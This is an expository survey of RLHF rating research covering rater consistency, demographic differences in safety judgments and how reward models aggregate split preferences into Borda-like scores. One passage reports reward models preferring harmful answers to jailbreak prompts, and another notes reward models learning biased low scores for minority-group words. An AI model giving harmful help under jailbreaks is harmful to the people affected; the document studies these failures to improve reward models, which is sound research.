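Now suppose no rater ever makes a mistake, but three quarters of raters firmly prefer one answer in each pair and the rest firmly prefer the other. By the same arithmetic, two randomly chosen raters agree 62.5% of the time.

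| | Shared standard, frequent slips | Firm, opposing opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for the more popular answer | 75% | 75% |
| Two raters agree | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| A rater agrees with their own earlier choice | 62.5% | 100% |

Hiring more raters wouldn't show which explanation is right. With 11 raters per pair, the majority picks the more popular answer about 97% of the time in both cases. The vote corrects mistakes in the first case but overrules a quarter of the population in the second. For any single pair, the only way to tell the two cases apart is to ask the same people again.

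Few projects have raters repeat their own comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten people do so, and they favored the same side 68% of the time overall, but 74% when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. People who pick their usual favorite 80% of the time would repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and two such people with identical tastes would also agree only 68% of the time. If this is typical, an agreement rate between 60% and 70% is weak evidence that raters want different things. But the test covered only 75 comparisons, and it counted a switch to "about the same" as inconsistent.

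Dsouza and Kovatchev tested consistency another way, by having participants compare answers side by side and, on a separate occasion, score each answer alone from 1 to 5. A person's scores implied the same preference as their direct choice 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different people's choices matched. But a person favored opposite answers in the two formats only 12% of the time, while two raters comparing answers side by side chose opposite answers 19% of the time. Most of the inconsistency within a person came from having a preference in one format and none in the other.

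The format also affected which pairs of answers raters disagreed on. Only about a quarter of the pairs that sharply divided raters in one format also did so in the other, so a low agreement rate isn't a fixed property of a pair.

### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined disagreement in two datasets drawn mainly from real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, and four raters compared each pair. HelpSteer2, a predecessor of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5.

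The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters favored different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, each answer had at least one rater who considered it significantly better. NVIDIA's original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who used it would have seen more agreement among raters than there was.

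The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
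| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

In one example, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One answer described the server in ordinary sentences, and the other displayed a command prompt. Both answers are reasonable readings of the request. In another example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift and got one answer of 356 words and one of 53.

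Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preferences and not from raters' errors. The examples make this plausible, but the causes are the researchers' own interpretations of the pairs. A large difference in length could explain why raters disagreed, but the study has no repeat ratings, so we don't know whether someone who chose the short answer would choose it again a week later.

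The study's finding about reward models doesn't depend on which interpretation is right. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a split vote should produce a small gap between scores. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models and tested them on pairs they hadn't seen. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict raters' combined scores produced an average gap of 1.57 points when raters agreed and still produced one of 1.34 points when they were sharply split. The average gap was 0.86 points on pairs that most raters considered tied.

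The researchers also tested whether a small gap could help identify sharply split pairs, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, and training on every rater's vote instead of the majority's didn't help. Models that predicted a range of likely scores for each answer did better, scoring up to 0.65. AI graders had a similar problem. On MultiPref, one grader named a winner in 73.8% of pairs on which raters diverged and 73.1% of pairs on which they agreed.

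### Answers without settled preferences

Zhang and colleagues assume that people's disagreements reflect actual preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research and psychology to describe three ways a rating can fail to reflect a settled preference for the quality that designers had in mind.

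A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked several political questions more than once, their earlier and later answers were only weakly related. Respondents may give an opinion to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Lambert's comparison scale makes such answers more likely because it has no midpoint.

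A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people react differently to a treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when the same treatment is described as having a 10% death rate. Such answers reveal something about what a person cares about, but a different wording may bring out a different concern.

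Raters may also interpret the same word differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and easy to act on to a third. Each rater could score the same response identically every time, so repeat ratings can't detect the problem. Researchers would have to interview raters or use statistical tests for differences in interpretation.

### Testing raters' consistency

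Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, they found 683 pairs of very similar exchanges that the same person had scored. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of the pairs, or 20%. But the answers were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one answer better.

The researchers then examined 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four signs of confusion or inattention, and one a real but unsettled view. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.

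The researchers selected the 44 cases because their scores conflicted, so these shares don't show how common non-attitudes are. They also classified the greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't imagine a preference that would explain its scores, but raters may have been comparing it with other answers. PRISM's raters scored up to four models' opening answers together on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect," according to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same participants. The same plain greeting might score lower next to a warmer one than next to a broken one.

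In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts that the same people had rated. They considered three pairs equivalent in meaning, and for the other four they decided which prompt was worse. On the equivalent pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. On the other four, people rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher 7.9% of the time. One person rated a request for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

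The type of inconsistency affects whether adding raters would help. Two versions of a question about finding flaws in an app produced large differences for 22% of raters, but the individual shifts almost canceled out, and the average ratings were only 1.1 points apart. For the reactor prompts, 24% of raters showed large differences, and the averages were 14.9 points apart. More raters would improve the estimate for the app question, but they wouldn't remove the effect of wording on the reactor question.

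The result with the largest apparent consequences comes from filtering raters. For each rater, the researchers measured how much the harm ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings:

inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance in a random group of the same size

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores are no more alike within a theme than across themes. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm ratings that averaged about 13 points higher than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with 50 points as the cutoff. They report that removing the high-ratio raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

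That figure is weaker evidence of missing preferences than it seems, because the ratio compares ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same one. Within a theme such as weapons, a rater could sensibly give 5 to a question about the history of gunpowder and 95 to a request for a bomb recipe, and those ratings would vary widely. Someone who gives every weapons question 90 and milder themes 20 has a low ratio and looks consistent. The filter may therefore favor people who condemn whole subjects, which would also help explain their higher average ratings.

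In an appendix, the researchers report that 17 labels flipped when only the low-ratio raters voted, and 11 flipped when only the high-ratio raters did. Because labels flipped in both cases, part of the effect may come from changing who votes on close cases. The researchers say it is unknown whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

### Inconsistent choices can still express a value

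A rater who picks answer A in 75% of repeated comparisons has a weak but real preference for it, yet any two of that rater's answers will conflict 37.5% of the time. Among 100 such raters, A would get about 75 votes, compared with about 50 among 100 raters with no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such weak preferences can be reasonable, but they object to treating them the same as non-attitudes or choices that change with irrelevant details.

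*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that people's answers can vary even when their values are stable. More than 400 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that the researchers repeated within and across sessions. The patients differed in eight respects, such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list.

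People departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and did so more often when the considerations were closely balanced. The researchers also estimated how each person weighed the eight factors in each session. Of 404 participants, 55 changed their answers more than most but kept comparatively stable weights. Another 153 were less stable than most in both their answers and their weights.

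Many participants came to rely more on a few factors over time. They may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers often can't distinguish a legitimate change of mind from an arbitrary one by choices alone, and also need people's reasons. Participants were making moral choices between patients, however, and preferences between chatbot answers may be less stable.

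The PRISM participants show a similar contrast between general wishes and particular choices. When 530 of them returned after two years, 92% agreed that their earlier description of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences, though it is easy to agree with one's own old statement. Within a single session, the model a person scored highest also came first in that person's ranking only 68.8% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance with four models.

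*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzes 29,347 of the original PRISM ratings and finds stable differences in how much people reward certain features, especially length. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the comments came from earlier conversations. This would be unlikely if their ratings were only noise.

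Even so, these stable differences barely helped predict individual choices. Most people had only about six conversations, too few to estimate their tastes well. Personal information improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's shared preferences improved them by 1.11 points.

Statistical methods can also separate stable differences between raters from noise without repeating the same item, if raters judge many items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides disagreement into parts due to the item, the rater and the combination of particular raters. In its case study, raters' stable tendencies contributed more to disagreement than ambiguity in the items did, and certain pairs of raters consistently agreed or clashed. An inconsistent rater may therefore still have values, though a single choice by that rater is poor evidence of what they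 are.

### What each explanation means for open instructions

| Why raters disagree | What repeat ratings would show | What designers can do |
|---|---|---|
| They share a standard but make mistakes | Frequent contradictions | Collect more ratings, since independent mistakes tend to cancel out |
| They firmly want different things | Stable choices | Keep the split, or openly decide whose view will prevail |
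| They have no opinion | Choices close to coin flips | Let raters say so, and leave those answers out |
| They form an opinion on the spot | Choices that shift with wording or context | Test several wordings and allow more time |
| They interpret "helpful" differently | Stable choices | Define the word or ask separate questions |

Open instructions work best when raters have real preferences and understand the question in roughly the same way. They can work despite many individual mistakes, but they don't protect against mistakes that most raters share. Designers can also influence the results without defining anything, because the order of the answers and the wording of the question can affect what raters reward if they form their preferences on the spot.

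Detailed instructions could raise agreement in any of these cases, so higher agreement wouldn't show which problem they had solved. For example, a rule to prefer the shorter answer would remind raters who already hold that standard but forget to apply it. It would also give raters with no opinion a shared way to choose, and it would overrule raters who want more detail. Only the first effect would make the ratings a better record of what raters value.

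The difference also matters for attributes the instructions don't list, such as privacy. A team that discards pairs with high disagreement, or raters who often depart from the majority, may remove the only votes for privacy in its data. If the team instead filtered raters by whether they agree with themselves, it would keep consistent votes for privacy, but it would also keep any equally consistent votes for flattery.

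Such a check needn't be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project with 10,000 ratings would cost $250.

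## How far ratings depend on who the raters are

If raters disagree partly because they want different things, a company that hires different people may end up with a different model. Critics of open instructions see this as a danger, because an assistant's values could depend on where a contractor happened to recruit. The seriousness of the danger depends on who does the rating and how much people's judgments vary with their backgrounds.

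### The raters behind InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

OpenAI and Anthropic both surveyed the raters for their 2022 projects, and the two workforces had little in common. Anthropic gave the high-priority tasks to a regular group of about 30 people, while a larger general group mostly worked on harmlessness.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, regular group | Anthropic, general group |
|---|---|---|---|
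| People who answered | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Most common nationality or location | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17% | US | US |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Women | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 71% | 64% |

OpenAI had about 40 raters, and fewer than half replied to its survey, so each respondent accounts for about five percentage points in the results. The company couldn't hire contractors by demographic group for legal reasons, so it asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognize.

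*Decoding Alignment* describes Anthropic's raters as 68% White, but that figure covers only the regular group. Of the 115 people from the general group, 94 were White, ten were Black and one was Hispanic or Latino. They mostly judged harm, and a rater's background plausibly matters more for that than for judging a cover letter.

A few people also did most of the work. About half of Anthropic's regular group came from Mechanical Turk, and that half usually produced 80% to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons, so the comparisons mostly reflected the tastes of roughly 15 people. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which describes Anthropic's efforts to provoke its models into bad behavior, reports that a minority of the 324 crowdworkers wrote the overwhelming majority of the conversations. Because the survey of these workers was anonymous, the researchers couldn't check whether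 people from different groups attacked the models differently.

Google had 116 people rate the safety of its chatbot LaMDA. *LaMDA* (2022) acknowledges that the company's crowdworkers may not have resembled its users, and that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among them.

### Rater pools in 2025 and 2026

Today's rater pools are much larger and harder to describe. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention only "several data work platforms" that engage and manage the workers, according to *Decoding Alignment*. The Dutch research group SOMO linked Amazon to 18 firms that supply human data work, and Google and Microsoft to 15 each. A company that buys ratings through so many intermediaries may know little about the raters.

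Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimates that data annotation provided 200,000 earning opportunities in the US in 2024. Scale AI, which sells annotated data, hosts the report and has an interest in making the industry look important. But the report admits that relatively little is known about the workers. To fill part of this gap, the union AWU-CWA and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15, though their subject was working conditions.

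Some of the new raters are specialists. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that suppliers contract with lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers. Surge AI, another supplier, pays between $20 and $500 an hour depending on skill, and says most of its workers live in English-speaking countries. The 2022 surveys are therefore a poor guide to who trains current models.

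### Measuring a group difference

Most projects collect one to five ratings per item, which is too few to compare groups. Google researchers built the DICES dataset to make such comparisons possible. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The team removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 judgments of every conversation.

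*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports on a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. A panel of five drawn from this pool would typically include about one Black rater and one White rater, too few to reveal the gap.

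Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, and one striking example can't show that groups differ generally. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, look for a pattern across all the conversations by comparing two kinds of agreement:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement with everyone else

Both measures correct for chance agreement, as kappa does. An index of 1 means a group's members agree with each other as much as with outsiders. A higher index suggests a shared outlook, and a lower one suggests the category combines people who differ. To test whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and count how often a random group produces a value at least as extreme.

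Homan and colleagues use a multilevel model instead, which splits each rating into parts:

rating = overall level + rater's tendency + conversation's tendency + demographic effects + leftover variation

The model includes each rater's tendency because one unusually strict person contributes hundreds of ratings. Without it, the model would treat those ratings as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence that the person's whole group is strict.

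### Which groups stood out

Neither age nor gender alone was significantly associated with the DICES ratings in the GRASP analysis. Among the racial and ethnic groups, Latine raters had the highest index, 1.14. Effects were larger when Prabhakaran and colleagues combined race and gender.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
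| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

White men agreed with each other largely because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe," while the ratio for all raters was about two to one. But the groups at the top and bottom of the table contain nine people each, and few of the results remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Even Latine women, the group that agreed most, scored only 0.238 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so people of the same race and gender still often disagree.

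For the multilevel model, Homan and colleagues added 990 conversations, which raters in the United States and India had judged in two rounds, for a total of 252 raters. Race alone made no clear difference for most groups, and the effect of gender alone was uncertain. However, East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to rate a conversation unsafe, and South Asian women were less likely than White raters of either gender to rate one safe. The model has no term for country, and many of the South Asian raters presumably lived in India, so some of the apparent effect of ethnicity may be an effect of nationality.

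The age results are hard to use. Homan and colleagues write that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but in the caption of their chart, "unsafe" ratings fall with age. The reported ages of the raters also differ between studies. Aroyo and colleagues count 49 members of Generation Z and 27 people from Generation X or older among the 104 raters, while Prabhakaran and colleagues count 34 and 42.

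It is also hard to say how much demographics matter overall. Differences between individual raters and between individual conversations account for 58.8% of the variation in ratings, and adding demographics and the round of data collection raises this to 60.4%. That small increase may understate the role of demographics, because the differences between individual raters already include any differences between their demographic groups. When individual differences are left out, demographics and round together account for 28.1%. But the biggest differences were between rounds, which used different raters and partly different conversations, so the share due to demographics alone could be anywhere below 28.1%.

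Differences between countries may be larger. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analyzed D3, a dataset in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media comments were. The index was 1.31 for North America and 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa, higher than for any of the US groups in the table. It reached 2.23 for people over 50 in the Chinese cultural sphere, but only because their agreement with outsiders was close to zero (0.061), and their agreement with each other was also low (0.137).

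In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) compared the Indian and American raters and found that the Americans' answers were much more alike than the Indians'. They also had 19 people rate in both rounds, four months apart. Eleven contradicted themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Ten contradictions may not be many for someone who answered 25 questions about each conversation, but thousands suggest that some apparent differences between people are noise.

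### Background is a poor guide to individuals

If group differences were large, knowing someone's demographics should help predict their ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States. The ratings came from five datasets, which covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and safety (the DICES dataset).

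The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict how a particular person would rate a text. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number for the rater, or both. On new texts rated by people whose ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions somewhat, but the ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number made no substantial difference.

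The team then tested the models on raters who were not in the training data, and demographics gave almost no advantage over the text alone. The earlier improvement had come mainly from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the data. If only one rater is a Black woman in her sixties with a master's degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her rating habits without learning anything about other people like her.

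Other evidence supports this. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments, with ten people per scenario each choosing the better of two actions. On average, every demographic group was about equally inclined to choose actions that displayed a given trait, though groups could still disagree about particular scenarios in ways that cancel out. Choices in the Community Alignment survey also varied widely within each country, and raters' personal information barely helped to predict PRISM's ratings.

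### Small effects can still change the result

These findings don't rule out group differences that matter for training. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer answer A to answer B, and the groups are the same size. Knowing a rater's group raises the chance of guessing that person's choice from 50% to only 60%, and it explains 4% of the variation in choices. But a company that hires only from the first group will train its reward model to score A about 0.4 points higher than B, and a company that hires only from the second will do the reverse. Taking a majority vote widens the gap. The arithmetic of Condorcet's jury theorem implies that the majority of 101 raters would nearly always choose A if they came from the first group and B if they came from the second.

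The lynching conversation shows how this could happen in a real pool. If the 94 White and ten Black workers who answered Anthropic's survey had voted at the same rates as the DICES raters, about 39% would have called the conversation unsafe. In a pool with equal numbers of each, 53% would have, and the majority label would have changed to unsafe.

Such cases are probably uncommon in everyday use, so a rater's race may matter a great deal for a few conversations and very little for most. The people in the DICES conversations were trying to provoke a chatbot, and about 22% of the conversations concern race. OpenAI's raters flagged only about 7% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model as sensitive. Homan and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters' demographics were more strongly related to their judgments of anti-Black posts than to their judgments of vulgar ones.

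Small pools also look worse because demographics are weak predictors. If most differences are between individuals, balancing a pool by race and gender won't make 20 people representative. Suppose half of the public firmly prefers answer A, and a company picks 20 raters at random. About half the time, at least 12 of the 20 will be on the same side, which is as lopsided as the groups in the example above. The typical error is 11 percentage points with 20 raters and 2.5 with 400. When 15 people do most of the rating for a project, their personal quirks may be a bigger problem than their demographics.

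### Whose judgments models reproduce

Some evidence suggests that the choice of raters affects a finished model. For example, models trained on ratings from Sana and colleagues' lottery panel followed a US public's stated principles better than models trained on ratings from the full pool. That experiment changed the whole mix of raters at once, so it can't show what any one group contributed.

Researchers have also checked which people AI graders resemble. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether an AI grader preserves the signal that a pool of human raters shares. On the DICES conversations, four models passed: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. When the test was repeated within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latine raters, which a company would have missed if it had checked its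 grader only against the whole pool. Latine raters also had the highest index of any ethnic group in the GRASP analysis, and a grader with a different outlook would plausibly stand out most in a group whose members agree.

Results from other data are less consistent. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares the labels that language models give in content moderation with those of people from different regions. On three of the datasets used to profile the models, the models' labels were consistently least like those of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most like those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. On a fourth, the closest group depended on the model. It was Indian men aged 30 to 50 for one small Llama model and young Arab men for a small Qwen model.

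The difficulty of the item may matter more than who the raters are. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), the best predictor of whether a model agreed with a rater was how much people disagreed about the text, far ahead of the rater's gender, race or education.

### Would detailed instructions close the gap?

Specific questions don't remove group differences by themselves. DICES asked raters 16 specific questions, about matters such as incitement to hatred, misinformation and political endorsements, and a single "yes" made the conversation unsafe. The differences in the table appeared even with these questions. They might have been larger with an open question such as "is this safe?", but DICES can't show this because every rater got the same form. D3 can't show it either, because all its raters used the same scale.

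Google's in-house experts, who define its guidelines for raters, labeled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. If Google trained raters to match its experts, the majority's verdict would change on about a third of the conversations, nearly always to "unsafe." Agreement between groups would probably rise, and White men, who chose "safe" most readily, would presumably have to change their answers the most.

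A smaller gap between groups therefore doesn't prove that there is less bias. If the guidelines had told raters to treat any casual reference to racial violence as unsafe, most raters of every race would have marked the lynching conversation unsafe, and the gap would have nearly closed. A rule to mark a reply unsafe only if it contains a slur or a threat would also have closed the gap, but by overruling most of the Black raters.

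Instructions can also narrow a gap by giving raters knowledge they lack, without dictating the answer. Some raters may not have thought about what a lynching tree was, and a sentence of history might have changed their minds.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly giving members of each group an open question, the same question with background information, or one of two detailed rules that call for opposite ratings. If background information alone made the groups' ratings more similar, much of the gap would have come from unequal knowledge. If the ratings became more similar only under the rules, and raters followed whichever rule they got, they would be applying the guideline writers' view instead of their own.

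## What reward models and optimization do with raters' values

Even if raters notice privacy, warmth or some other unlisted attribute and choose accordingly, the reward model and the optimization that follows can change the values they expressed.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

When raters use different criteria, the reward model still has to put the answers in one order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved which order that is. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but doesn't reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity, a passing mood or a personal reading of "helpful." When there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate:

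Borda(A) = average, over the answers B it could face, of P(A chosen over B)

The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that every pair of answers comes up equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score, independently of the others. The fit must also have a finite solution, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees.

The result follows from the way designers fit the Bradley-Terry model, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Raising A's score slightly changes the loss in proportion to the gap between A's predicted and actual average win rates. At the best fit, no small change reduces the loss, so that gap must be zero:

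average over B of sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = Borda(A)

The reward model therefore predicts every answer's average win rate correctly, even if it mispredicts individual pairs. Because the sigmoid is always increasing, an answer with a higher average win rate against the same set of answers also has a higher score.

Suppose the instruction is "pick the better answer," and the model can give a direct answer, a hedged answer or a refusal. Of the raters, 55% rank them direct, hedged, refusal. The other 45% rank them hedged, refusal, direct. If all pairs come up equally often, the results are:

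| Answer | Wins against direct | Wins against hedged | Wins against refusal | Sum of win rates | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Hedged | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 | 1.52 |
| Refusal | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 | 0 |

The hedged answer scores highest, although a majority of raters prefers the direct answer to each alternative. From these scores, the reward model predicts that 63% of raters would choose the hedged answer over the direct one, when only 45% do. It also predicts that 82% would choose the hedged answer over a refusal, when all of them do. The two errors cancel out in the average.

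The hedged answer leads because the sample includes refusals, which it always beats. If the team drops refusals from the sample, the direct answer wins by 55% to 45%. If the team instead draws pairs at random from a pool that includes refusals, and two answers of the same kind split the vote evenly, the hedged answer scores highest only when refusals make up more than 10% of the pool. A new version of the model that refuses less often could therefore reverse the ranking even if no rater changed their mind.

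In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove the related result that adding near-copies of an existing answer can substantially change the scores. They propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but someone then has to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

### Who chose the rule?

The Borda count is a defensible way to settle the example, since nobody ranks the hedged answer last and 45% of raters rank the direct answer last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule favors broadly acceptable answers over ones with both strong support and strong opposition, and that critics think it rewards blandness. A designer might choose it for a general-purpose assistant, but in ordinary training nobody chooses it, and raters don't know that their choices will count this way.

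Routine decisions about the data can also change the voting rule. Many teams take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote, and the direct answer then comes first. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that different training losses also implement different voting rules, so designers could choose the rule deliberately.

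*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single person labels each comparison, as happened for most of InstructGPT's data. But one rater's choice may not match the majority's. If a different randomly chosen rater judged each of the three pairs in the example, the hedged answer would win both its comparisons 45% of the time and the direct answer only 30% of the time.

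Under the Borda count, raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If everyone in the 55% group falsely claimed to prefer refusals to hedged answers, the sums would become 1.10 for direct answers, 0.90 for hedged answers and 1.00 for refusals, and the group's favorite, direct answers, would win. Few paid raters know enough about the training process to try this.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly a rater prefers one response to another, which is a more serious limitation. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices would make the assistant mention the grants less, which would be slightly more convenient for most users but would badly hurt the few who need the money.

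No method can reliably tell from comparisons alone which answer raters think is better on average. Suppose half of the raters think answer B is 3 points better than A, and the other half think it is 1 point worse. In a different population, half think B is 1 point better and half think it is 3 points worse. Both populations split 50–50, although B is better on average in the first and worse in the second. Because votes don't record how strongly raters feel, a rater who rejects an answer for exposing a stranger's address casts the same vote as one who dislikes its bullet points.

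### Two standards in one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At first, the reward models could predict from the prompt which standard applied, because most of the provocative prompts came from the harmlessness part. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

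They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful help. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 25% for one trained on the mixture and 4% for one trained only on harmlessness. However, the model trained only on harmlessness was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

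As a remedy, they propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that raters applied different standards, and designers can then judge the answer by the low end. In the more successful version, this cut the jailbreak rate to 13%, with 66% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary reward model. Models that predict a range also did better at spotting split preferences in *Diverging Preferences*.

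Because the relabeling created much of the conflict, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary data. But open instructions could easily produce the same situation, since a prompt contains no information about how a particular rater understood "better."

The remedy might also help with rare attributes. If one rater in 20 strongly objects to exposed addresses, the low end of the range could reflect that objection even though the average barely does. But the remedy would also give extra influence to one rater in 20 who strongly dislikes being corrected.

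### Values that come from pretraining

The Borda result assumes that each answer's score can vary independently of the others. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, which lets it score answers nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can put two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees about them. Training prioritizes differences that appear in many comparisons or strongly affect the loss, so the model could give too little weight to a rare attribute even if every rater favors it.

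A reward model also has leanings before it is trained on any ratings, because designers usually build it from an existing language model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had each of ten open reward models score every item in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Google's Gemma scored "love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest.

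Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals." The researchers suspect that these words appear disproportionately in answers that raters rejected as unsafe. If so, raters may have rejected those answers because they were abusive, and the reward models may have learned to give low scores to the words for the groups being abused.

A follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, before anyone rates its answers. The researchers used 54 variations of the question and lists of words that psychologists associate with particular values. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success," higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked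 words about relationships higher. The pretrained models they were built on showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

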